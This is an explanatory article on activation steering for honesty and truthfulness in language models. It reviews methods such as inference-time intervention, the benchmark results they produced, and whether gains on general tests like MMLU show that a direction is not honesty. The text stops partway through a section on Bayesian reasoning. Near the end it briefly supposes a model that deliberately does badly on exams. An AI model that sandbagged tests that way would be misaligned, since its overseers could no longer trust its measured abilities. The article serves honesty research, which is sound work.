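# Capability Gains from Honesty and Truthfulness Steering: Do They Show That the Direction Is Not Honesty?

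## What is a steering direction, and how do honesty, truthfulness, correctness and confidence differ?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers pick a property such as politeness or honesty, find a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with it, and push those numbers along that direction as the model writes. The method takes little compute and works on any model whose internals a researcher can access. In some experiments that aimed to make models more honest or more truthful, the steered models also did better on tests of general knowledge. The interpretation of that improvement depends on what goes into the direction and on exactly what "honest" and "truthful" mean.

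### From activations to a direction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each of its layers, often several dozen, every token has a vector that represents the text so far. The vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. The vector passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as reading the stream, computing something and adding the result back in. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because layers add to the stream, a vector that a researcher adds partway through is carried towards the output, and the later layers use it in their computations.

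Steering does just that:

x' = x + αv

Here x is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering direction, and the number α sets the strength of the push.

The most common way to get v needs only two sets of examples, say honest answers and dishonest ones. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activation at one layer for each example, averages each set and subtracts:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

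where μ⁺ is the average for the honest set and μ⁻ the average for the dishonest set. In the version that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets out, the examples come in pairs that share a prompt, one response showing the behaviour and the other not. Other details vary. Some methods, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises them, use a single pair and add v at one token; others use many pairs and add it at every token.

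The other way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as true or false from activations. A linear probe computes p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe's score rises fastest in the direction of w, so w can serve as v.

Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

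The two methods can produce quite different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. If the examples also vary along a second feature whose direction is not at right angles to truth, the probe's weights tilt to reduce interference from that feature, which helps classification. The difference of means does not tilt. (With unlimited data, and the same spread in both classes, the weights point along Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the matrix describing that spread.) The tilt matters a good deal for steering. Marks and Tegmark took directions from true and false statements about cities and added them while the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The difference of means moved the model's verdict 77% of the way from its usual treatment of false statements to its usual treatment of true ones. The probe's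 weights moved it only 13%, although both directions classified those statements about equally well. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that adding the probe's weights will change the model's behavior.

A negative α pushes away from the property and a positive α pushes towards it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of α's size in a simplified model and checks the results on eleven real ones. As α grows from zero, the steered concept appears in the output more often, mostly along an S-shaped curve. Most individual tokens first become more likely, then less likely as a few others take up more of the probability. At very large α the output no longer depends on the prompt, because αv is much larger than x.

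They also proved that when the steering strength α is close to zero, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text grows with α², with no linear term, so a small push in either direction makes the predictions worse. The proof assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly, but the real models showed the same U-shape. A steered model can still score higher on an exam, because an exam covers a narrow kind of text and usually only the top-ranked answer counts.

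### What the examples put into the direction

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, whether or not the researcher intended it. To see this, write each activation as a sum of features, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one feature and each f is the amount of it in the example. The difference of means is then

v = (f̄₁⁺ − f̄₁⁻)d₁ + (f̄₂⁺ − f̄₂⁻)d₂ + …

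with a bar for the average over a set. A feature that both sets contain in equal measure cancels, and every other feature enters v in proportion to the gap. Suppose every honest example is also correct, confident and fluent, while the dishonest ones are wrong, hesitant and clumsy. Then v holds all four properties and steering pushes on all four. Nobody can see this by looking at v, since the numbers in an activation carry no labels. Nor is the case far-fetched. The handiest source of "honest" examples is a list of true statements, with false ones for contrast, and in such a list honesty and correctness never come apart.

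Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built mean-based directions for ten concepts, once from balanced examples and once from a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. With the skewed set, the cosine between the steering direction and the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 means the same direction, 0 means no overlap), and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component by hand raised the score to 0.583.

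An answer label can contaminate a direction just as a topic can. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines directions that contrast a model's successes with its failures on a test with two possible answers, "entailment" and "contradiction". If the failures are concentrated in one label, v is close to the difference between the labels, and steering may only make the model prefer one of them.

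Marks and Tegmark give the example closest to honesty. They built a direction from text that makes no factual claims, contrasting likely last words with unlikely ones, and added it in the same Spanish vocabulary test. It moved the 13-billion-parameter model's output on false statements 70% of the way to "true", almost as far as the direction built from true and false statements about cities. A direction based only on plausibility therefore passed a causal test for truth. This may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in that vocabulary set, though Marks and Tegmark leave the question open.

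One remedy is to choose examples that break the link between truth and probability. In plain statements about cities, truth correlates with probability (0.85). In statements with "not", the correlation is negative (−0.63), because "France" is a likely but false way to finish "The city of Paris is not in". Using both kinds of statement should cancel much of the probability component, and the effect on verdicts rose from 77% to 85%. But this method does not always help. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones, the effect dropped from 71% to 26%, which surprised them. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) also notes that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on what the later layers compute from it. A v with no confidence component could therefore still change confidence in later layers.

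### Honesty, truthfulness, correctness, confidence, calibration

Honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is right. Truthfulness means not asserting falsehoods. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put both in logical form and add a third property, being undeluded, that connects them:

- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
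- Undeluded: for every statement S, if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs is therefore truthful. This means a system can become more truthful either because its statements better match its beliefs or because its beliefs better match the world. Only the first is a gain in honesty, but both can raise a truthfulness score, so the score alone can't show whether honesty improved. A system can also become more truthful by saying less. As Evans and colleagues point out, a system that never states anything is honest and truthful by default.

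Judging whether a statement is honest requires comparing it with what the speaker believes, and it is unclear in what sense language models have beliefs. To test honesty separately from accuracy, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie.

An answer is correct if it matches an external answer key. Correctness differs from truthfulness when a model declines to answer, which is truthful but scores no marks. Confidence is how strongly the model favours its answer, right or wrong. On a multiple-choice question, a natural measure of confidence is the probability of the chosen option. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of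 answers, not of a single answer.

Take the question of how many chromosomes a human body cell contains. The answer key says 46.

| Case | Model believes | Model answers | Confidence | Honest | Truthful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and wrong | 48 | 48 | 60% | yes | no | no |
| Dishonest and accidentally right | 48 | 46 | 90% | no | yes | yes |
| Right and unsure | 46 | 46 | 40% | yes | yes | yes |
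| Wrong and sure | 23 | 23 | 97.5% | yes | no | no |
| Declining to answer | 46 | "No comment" | none | yes | yes | no |

Only the "wrong and sure" answer is real; the other cases are invented. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, answered 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. It is an assumption that GPT-3 in some sense believed this, but an exam question gives little reason to lie. GPT-3 was poorly calibrated beyond this one question, with its average confidence up to 24 percentage points away from its accuracy in some subjects.

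In the accidentally right case, steering the model towards honesty would make it lose a mark. With an ordinary lie, where the model believes 46 and says 48, the same steering would make the answer both honest and correct. Whether a pure honesty direction could raise an exam score depends on how often each case occurs in that exam.

### MMLU and TruthfulQA

MMLU, the test that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, measures general knowledge and problem solving. It has 15,908 four-option questions from 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. In the original set-up, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the scorer selects whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. The score is the share of questions where that letter matches the key, so guessing scores 25% on average. The model cannot decline to answer, and the size of the lead does not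 matter, so a correct top choice with a probability of 0.26 counts as much as one with 0.99. Steering therefore changes the result on a question only if it changes which letter is most probable.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat human misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and "seven years of bad luck" counts as a false answer. In the main version, the model writes a sentence, and a human or a specially trained judge model labels it true or false. "No comment" counts as true, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100%. Each answer therefore also gets a second label for whether it is informative, and many papers report a combined "true and informative" score.

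Papers do not all compute the combined score for truth and informativeness the same way. Lin and colleagues count the answers that are both true and informative, whereas Xenos and colleagues multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones. The two methods can give very different scores. In the original paper, the most truthful GPT-3 set-up gave 58% true answers and 63% informative ones, but only 21% of its answers were both. Multiplying would have given 37%.

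TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which uses the probability the model assigns to each true and false reference answer. Lin and colleagues score the share of the total probability that falls on the true answers. Li and colleagues award a point when the truthful answer ranks first. Steering that only makes a model more confident in the answers it already ranked highest can therefore change its probability share without changing its ranking score.

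Li and colleagues took their steering direction from TruthfulQA to make models more truthful, and MMLU scores rose as well. This is an off-target gain, an improvement on a test that the intervention did not aim at. It is a reason to doubt that the direction represents honesty, because an honest model and a dishonest one with the same knowledge should do about equally well on an exam where neither has a reason to lie. The direction may instead represent confidence, correctness or skill at multiple-choice tests. If so, a developer who presented the result as progress on honesty would be passing off a capability gain as a safety gain, a practice that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing" in the title of their paper. But a direction could also represent honesty and raise the score for some other reason. How much does a rise in general knowledge scores prove about what a direction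 represents, and can it ever show that the direction is not honesty?

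## Which truthfulness interventions have raised general knowledge scores, and by how much?

The best-known gain dates from June 2023, when Li and colleagues applied inference-time intervention (ITI) to Meta's LLaMA-7B and its MMLU score rose by 4.5 points. Researchers have since tried ITI on newer models and built stronger methods. Their results on general tests include gains, losses and many changes too small to distinguish from noise.

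### How inference-time intervention works

ITI steers individual attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The method finds the heads whose activations differ most clearly between true and false answers, then shifts only those activations.

1. Train one probe per head. Li and colleagues turned TruthfulQA's reference answers into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs with a true or false label. They ran each pair through the model, recorded every head's activation at the last token, and trained a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs. On the remaining fifth, the best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many did no better than chance.
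2. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, take the difference of means between true and false answers, and scale it to length 1. The probe only decides which heads to steer.
4. Measure the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and use it to set the size of the push.

While the steered model writes, each chosen head's activation x becomes

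x' = x + ασθ

where θ is the head's direction and σ is the standard deviation. The scaling makes the strength α comparable across heads: α = 15, the value that Li and colleagues settled on, moves every chosen head by 15 standard deviations. At higher strengths the model replied "I have no comment" more and more often. Steering all the heads also worked less well than steering 48.

### The gains on LLaMA-7B

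Li and colleagues took steering directions from half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. The steered model's answers were noticeably more truthful, and its score for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness rose from 30.5 to 42.3. Its multiple-choice score rose much less, from 25.7% to 28.8%. Random directions at the same strength left both scores almost unchanged, at 31.2 and 25.8%, so the improvement depended on the direction used.

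Li and colleagues then ran the steered model on three other tests without retuning anything. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.71% to 40.16% on MMLU.

The MMLU gain is larger than the 3.1-point gain on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but this is very weak evidence that ITI helped general knowledge more than truthfulness. The two figures come from different experiments, and the size of the truthfulness gain depends on which score is used. In another experiment, which took the directions from only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, the multiple-choice score rose by 0.2 points while the combined score rose by 13.

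Li and colleagues converted Natural Questions and TriviaQA into multiple-choice tests by asking GPT-4 for the most plausible false answer to each question. They counted how often LLaMA-7B gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Guessing would score 50%, so the unsteered model's 46.6% on Natural Questions means it gave the false answer the higher probability slightly more than half the time. Choosing a true answer over a plausible false one is close to what TruthfulQA measures, so the gains on these two tests are only partly off-target. MMLU is a clearer test of off-target gains because its wrong options come from exam writers.

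The MMLU gain is too large to be sampling error, which is about 0.4 points for each score if the run covered the full set of some 14,000 test questions. But LLaMA-7B started from a low score. It is a base model, trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, and its 35.71% was just 10.7 points above guessing. ITI widened that margin by about two fifths. Steering could have done this by improving the model's access to knowledge or by helping it handle the exam format. Li and colleagues suspected that the MMLU score rose because the benchmark's questions and answers resemble those in TruthfulQA.

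Li and colleagues reported results for random directions on TruthfulQA but not on MMLU, so it is also unknown whether steering in another direction would have raised the MMLU score. A good control would have to match the size of ITI's effect on the model's predictions as well as its α, because at the same α the random directions changed predictions on ordinary text less than a tenth as much as ITI did.

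### Later methods on models of the same size

In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained several probes per head, each at right angles to the others, and sampled activations from random points in an answer instead of only the last token. On LLaMA-7B, their method raised the combined TruthfulQA score from 29.6 to 50.2, a bigger gain than ITI's. Natural Questions rose only from 43.9% to 44.3%, which is within sampling error. Their unsteered Natural Questions score was 2.7 points below the one Li and colleagues reported for the same model, presumably because GPT-4 had written different false answers, so the choice of false answers can affect the score more than steering does.

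Truth Forest's gains may transfer weakly partly because of how it raises truthfulness. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version of Meta's next model trained for conversation, it corrected 14 of 23 answers in a category of trick questions about people with famous first names. In at least ten of those, the model had switched to "I have no comment", a response that doesn't help on a multiple-choice test.

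In *TruthX*, Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) trained a small network to split each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations into a part for truthfulness and a part for meaning, and then edited only the truthfulness part. Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 34.6% to 54.2%. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 54.9% to 59.6%, but accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed (66.75% to 66.79%). Scores on FACTOR, a test of choosing the factually correct continuation of a passage, rose by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

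Zhang and colleagues also ran ITI on the same tests, with quite different results from those of 2023. ITI added 2.9 points on Natural Questions, but lost 0.8 on TriviaQA and between 11 and 13 on each of the three parts of FACTOR. The Natural Questions score rose even though ITI did not improve the score on the multiple-choice version of its own target, TruthfulQA.

In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) modified ITI by choosing attention heads with non-linear probes and averaging activations over several tokens. They tested both versions on Llama-2-7B, apparently the chat version. Ordinary ITI barely changed the MMLU score (38.48% to 38.55%), while the non-linear version raised it to 40.31%. The non-linear version also gained 3.1 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 6.6 on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science facts.

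Hoscilowicz and colleagues must have used different settings for different tests, because the shift they report in the model's predictions on ordinary web text varies from test to test for the same intervention. For ordinary ITI, the shift is ten times as large in the OpenBookQA run as in the MMLU run. Some of the gains may therefore come from picking a good setting for each test. Ordinary ITI also steered the model only very weakly in the MMLU run, which could explain why its MMLU score didn't change.

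### Eight methods on seven models

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared eight steering methods for truthfulness on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, though they didn't test every method on the largest. They tuned each method on its target and used MMLU only as a blind check, not to choose settings.

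Of the 52 combinations of method and model, 25 raised the MMLU score, 26 lowered it and one left it unchanged. Nine of the gains and 16 of the losses exceeded two points.

Even some of the larger gains may be noise. ITI's largest gain was on Llama-3.2-1B, whose MMLU score rose from 29.6% to 34.3%. But in a separate experiment on toxic language, Skifstad and colleagues found that the same model scored 33.6% on MMLU without steering. Against that baseline, ITI's gain shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.7. Three other methods brought the model's score to between 32.9% and 34.4%, as one would expect if the first baseline had come out low. Using the second baseline also changes ITI's 2.0-point gain on Gemma-2-2B to a 0.6-point loss and reduces its gain on Llama-3-8B from 2.5 points to 1.2.

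The toxicity experiment does give some evidence that the truthfulness direction matters. When Skifstad and colleagues used ITI to reduce toxic language, MMLU scores fell by 2.8 to 4.4 points on five models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen-2.5-14B. The same five models scored three to five points higher with ITI aimed at truthfulness than with ITI aimed at toxicity, though the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly lower. Noise in the unsteered baselines can't explain these differences, because the comparison uses only steered scores. But the two versions may have differed in steering strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

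The runs that improved truthfulness most usually lowered MMLU, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greater truthfulness raised MMLU. Of the 15 runs that raised the combined TruthfulQA score by more than 15 points, 12 lowered MMLU. All nine runs with an MMLU gain above two points changed the combined score by 8 points or less. On Gemma-2-2B, ITI raised MMLU slightly while the combined score fell. Greater truthfulness could still benefit MMLU, because stronger interventions also do more damage to the model's other abilities, which could hide the benefit. A few entries look like copying errors, because two methods have truthfulness scores on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B that are identical to the last digit.

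The table gives changes in percentage points. "MC" is multiple-choice TruthfulQA and "T×I" is the combined score. The last column names the source.

| Model | Intervention | Change on target | Change on general tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | ITI | MC +3.1, T×I +11.8 | MMLU +4.5, Natural Questions +4.7, TriviaQA +1.5 | Li and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | Truth Forest | MC +3.2, T×I +20.6 | Natural Questions +0.4 | Chen and colleagues |
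| Llama-2-7B | ITI | MC +2.8 | MMLU +0.1, ARC −0.9, OpenBookQA +3.2 | Hoscilowicz and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | Non-linear ITI | MC +16.7 | MMLU +1.8, ARC +3.1, OpenBookQA +6.6 | Hoscilowicz and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | MC 0.0, T×I +0.5 | Natural Questions +2.9, TriviaQA −0.8, FACTOR −11.4 to −13.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TruthX | MC +19.6, T×I +33.6 | Natural Questions +4.7, TriviaQA 0.0, FACTOR +0.2 to +1.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
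| Llama-3.2-1B | ITI | T×I +5.6 | MMLU +4.6 | Skifstad and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | ITI | T×I +7.0 | MMLU +2.5 | Skifstad and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | ActAdd (adds a contrast vector) | T×I +12.9 | MMLU −18.1 | Skifstad and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | ODESteer | T×I +18.4 | MMLU −0.7 | Skifstad and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | ITI | T×I −2.1 | MMLU +0.2 | Skifstad and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | A-LQR (adjusts the push at each layer) | T×I +29.4 | MMLU −7.4 | Skifstad and colleagues |

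Scores are comparable only within a single source. *TruthX* reports a combined TruthfulQA score of 31.9 for the unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat, while *Truth Forest* reports 58.6, a gap as large as many of the improvements the methods achieve.

Some methods leave general ability roughly unchanged. HiDRA, from *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), raised the combined score on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while scores on tinyBenchmarks, a set of shortened standard tests, stayed close to those of the unsteered models. This is the desired result for a method meant to change only truthfulness.

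### Do the gains persist in stronger models?

ITI's gains are mostly smaller for models that score higher without steering. In Skifstad and colleagues' experiments, the three models that scored below 65% on MMLU gained 2.0 to 4.6 points, subject to the doubts about the baselines already described. The four that scored above 65% gained 0 to 1.0 points. Stronger models have fewer wrong answers to correct, but that can't fully explain their smaller gains, because a model at 79% still has plenty of room to gain four points. These are probably base models like LLaMA-7B, because Skifstad and colleagues list them without the label that usually marks an instruction-tuned version.

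The evidence on instruction-tuned models is more limited. The best examples of gains are TruthX's 4.7 points on Natural Questions and non-linear ITI's 1.8 points on MMLU, both from Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, one intervention aimed at honesty caused a large loss.

Most of the methods so far take their directions from true and false answers, so their designers were aiming at truthfulness. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) treats truthfulness and honesty as separate properties, and uses honesty as its detailed example of how to find, monitor and control a property inside a model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama-3.3-70B for honesty with a method called StTP lowered its MMLU score by 16 points at the strength chosen for use.

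The fall seems to come from where the method placed its boundary. StTP intervenes on tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, neutral text also fell on that side, so the method kept changing text that needed no correction. The same method largely preserved general ability when the target was compassion. A large loss can therefore come from a badly placed boundary, whatever the direction represents.

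## What does such a gain imply about what the direction represents?

Getting from "the MMLU score went up" to "the direction is not honesty" takes four premises:

1. Steering along the direction raised the score on a general knowledge test.
2. The rise came from that particular direction, not from chance or from the disturbance that any push causes.
3. A change in honesty alone would not have raised the score.
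4. If steering along a direction changes something besides honesty, the direction represents something besides honesty.

Even if all four are true, they show only that the direction is not pure honesty. All four would also be true of a vector that is mostly honesty with a little exam skill mixed in. To show that a direction contains no honesty, researchers would need evidence that steering along it fails to make the model more honest, and an exam score can't provide that evidence.

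The first premise holds for ITI on LLaMA-7B, but it is doubtful for some later models with unreliable baselines.

### Does the gain depend on the direction?

Steering can raise exam scores even when its target has no obvious link to truth. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports steering two Gemma-2 models towards 500 concepts from a catalogue of features found in Gemma. At low strengths, some of the interventions improved scores on tests they were not aimed at. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction on the smaller model, some of the MMLU gains vanished or turned into losses. A gain from disturbance alone should appear in either direction, so these gains depended on the direction. But nobody had picked the concepts for their connection to knowledge, so MMLU gains are not unique to truth directions.

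Improvements outside the target are also fairly common. *SteeringSafety* (2025) breaks down 990 side effects of steering on safety-related tests, across three models and five methods. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The count includes changes of any size, so noise probably produced some of the improvements.

Steering the opposite way is a useful control, but it can't show whether the direction represents honesty or correctness, because steering a model away from either should lower its score.

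### Do models know more than they say?

The best reply to the argument is that honesty can raise an exam score. A model may hold the right answer internally and still output a wrong one. Getting it to report that right answer would make it both more honest and more accurate.

Li and colleagues designed ITI around this idea. On TruthfulQA, they reported a 40-percentage-point difference between how accurately a probe could label answers from LLaMA-7B's activations and how accurately the model answered. They took this as a sign of a large gap between the information about truth in the model's activations and the answers it gave, and they meant ITI to close that gap.

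The two accuracies measure different tasks, though. The probe labels one supplied answer as true or false, so guessing gives 50%. Always choosing "false" would give about 56%, because TruthfulQA has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. The model has to write its own answer, which is harder. It could represent "seven years of bad luck" as false without having a true answer to give.

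Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Inside-Out*. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the correct answer where it was missing. They then measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe did this better than any score based on the model's output probabilities, with an average relative advantage of 40%. The advantage was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

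One of the questions was who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

In practice, this hidden knowledge helped only slightly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and choosing the most probable answer already gave 22.3%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when Gekhman and colleagues made sure that the correct answer was among the candidates. That larger gain may not carry over to an exam like MMLU. Such an exam also always lists the correct answer, but the list helps the model even without the probe, since the model no longer has to come up with the answer.

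### How much of that knowledge is really hidden?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that models have less hidden knowledge than the early comparisons implied. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. By the reasoning behind the 40-point gap, the model had almost complete knowledge of which conclusions were valid, and its answers revealed none of it.

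However, most of that information had reached the output. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", which Villuri and colleagues call the margin, had an AUC of 0.887. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for both valid and invalid ones, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the cut-off from zero to a better value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's AUC was still 0.076 higher than the margin's, but this gap shrank to 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

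Steering could produce the same repair. A fixed vector added near the output would shift the margin by roughly the same amount on every problem, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off. Villuri and colleagues didn't test this, but in principle it could raise accuracy by 31 points without adding any knowledge. It would be odd to call that a gain in honesty, because a model that always answers "yes" isn't lying when it gets half of the problems wrong.

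The apparent amount of hidden knowledge also depends on the baseline the probe is compared with. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) warns that leaving information out of an output-based baseline can make activations look more useful than they are. On multiple-choice questions, activations still improved error detection for a Llama model by 0.039, presumably in AUC, when the baseline included the full text of the response.

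*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with predictions based only on features of the question. Activations improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise, and made it worse on obscure questions. A probe may therefore predict correctness largely by detecting which questions are hard. Activations gave a larger improvement, 7.4 points, in predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up. That decision happens inside the model, whereas the correctness of an answer also depends on the world, and a model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

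*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest recent claim in favour of hidden knowledge. It uses the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions as a direction for scoring new answers. On ARC's harder questions, this method chose the right answer 80% of the time with Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 48% for choosing the answer text with the highest probability per token. But that baseline is weak because it scores each answer text separately, and showing the model all the options at once, as MMLU does, would probably give a much higher score. The direction also did not help with answers that a model had written itself. On TriviaQA, using it to choose among five such answers changed accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%.

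In some small models, probes do far better than prompting. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a probe on the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 scored 0.93 out of 1 at finding passages with parallel rhetoric, while the model scored 0.18 when prompted. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored 0.90 and 0.91 by prompting alone. Together with the shrinking gap in Villuri and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that stronger models' answers leave out less of the information they encode. That would fit the smaller MMLU gains on stronger models, although those models also have less to learn about the exam format.

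### Is failing to recall a fact dishonest?

A large gap between what a model has encoded and what it says need not involve honesty. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage it came from, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the relation. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly.

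When given time to think, models built for step-by-step reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know. A model that finds an answer after more thought was not concealing it. Most models also found reversed questions harder when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. Steering may therefore have less unrecalled knowledge to bring out on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, than on open questions.

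Whether bringing out such facts counts as honesty depends on what counts as a belief. If a belief is whatever a probe can read from the activations, every recovered fact makes the model more honest. If a belief is what the model consistently answers without pressure to lie, as in MASK, a fact the model doesn't give under neutral questioning isn't a belief yet, and steering that brings it out changes what the model believes. The second definition is closer to how we talk about people, since we don't call a student dishonest when they can't remember a date in an exam.

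### How many points can honesty add?

With either definition of belief, we can calculate how much honesty could add to an exam score. Suppose steering makes every answer match the model's belief, and leaves the beliefs themselves unchanged. Accuracy is then P(answer right) before steering and P(belief right) afterwards. Each of these has two parts:

P(belief right) = P(both right) + P(belief right, answer wrong)

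P(answer right) = P(both right) + P(belief wrong, answer right)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change:

change in accuracy = P(belief right, answer wrong) − P(belief wrong, answer right)

In an invented example, a model's answers differ from its beliefs on 10 of 100 exam questions. The belief is right on 6 of these, the answer is right on 3, and both are wrong on 1. If the model were fully honest, it would gain 6 marks and lose 3, so its score would rise by 3 points. If steering raised the score by 8 points, honesty would not explain the other 5.

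Steering might also match answers to beliefs on only some of the ten questions. The gain could then exceed 3 points but not 6, and it would reach 6 only if steering corrected the wrong answers and left the lucky correct ones unchanged. A direction that did this would track correctness more than honesty.

The calculation requires a way to measure the model's beliefs without steering, and it assumes that steering doesn't change them. Errors in measuring beliefs would create false mismatches and distort the result. If steering does change beliefs, the bound no longer holds, but any marks that come from better beliefs are a gain in knowledge, not in honesty. The model may also have no belief about some questions and only guess. Honesty doesn't improve its guesses, so these questions should add nothing on average.

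Honesty can explain all of ITI's 4.5-point gain on MMLU only if LLaMA-7B picked a wrong option while believing the right one on at least 4.5% of the questions, or roughly 600 of them. Li and colleagues didn't measure the model's beliefs about these questions, so we don't know whether it did. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that a probe might find hidden knowledge on that scale, but that many answers are unlikely to have been lies.

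By MASK's definition, an ordinary exam is a form of neutral questioning, so a model's answers should nearly always match its beliefs. Both terms in the formula are then close to zero, and so is the expected gain. TruthfulQA is different because a model that has learned to continue human text may repeat a popular misconception even if its activations mark it as false. A model probably chooses some of MMLU's wrong options for the same reason, so the expected gain from honesty on MMLU is small but not zero. The gain would be larger for a model that deliberately did badly on exams, but there is little reason to suspect this of LLaMA-7B, which had learned only to continue text.

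### How much should a gain change our minds?

A capability gain can make it less likely that the direction represents honesty without ruling it out. Bayes' rule calculates how much less likely by multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the observed result if that explanation is true, then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

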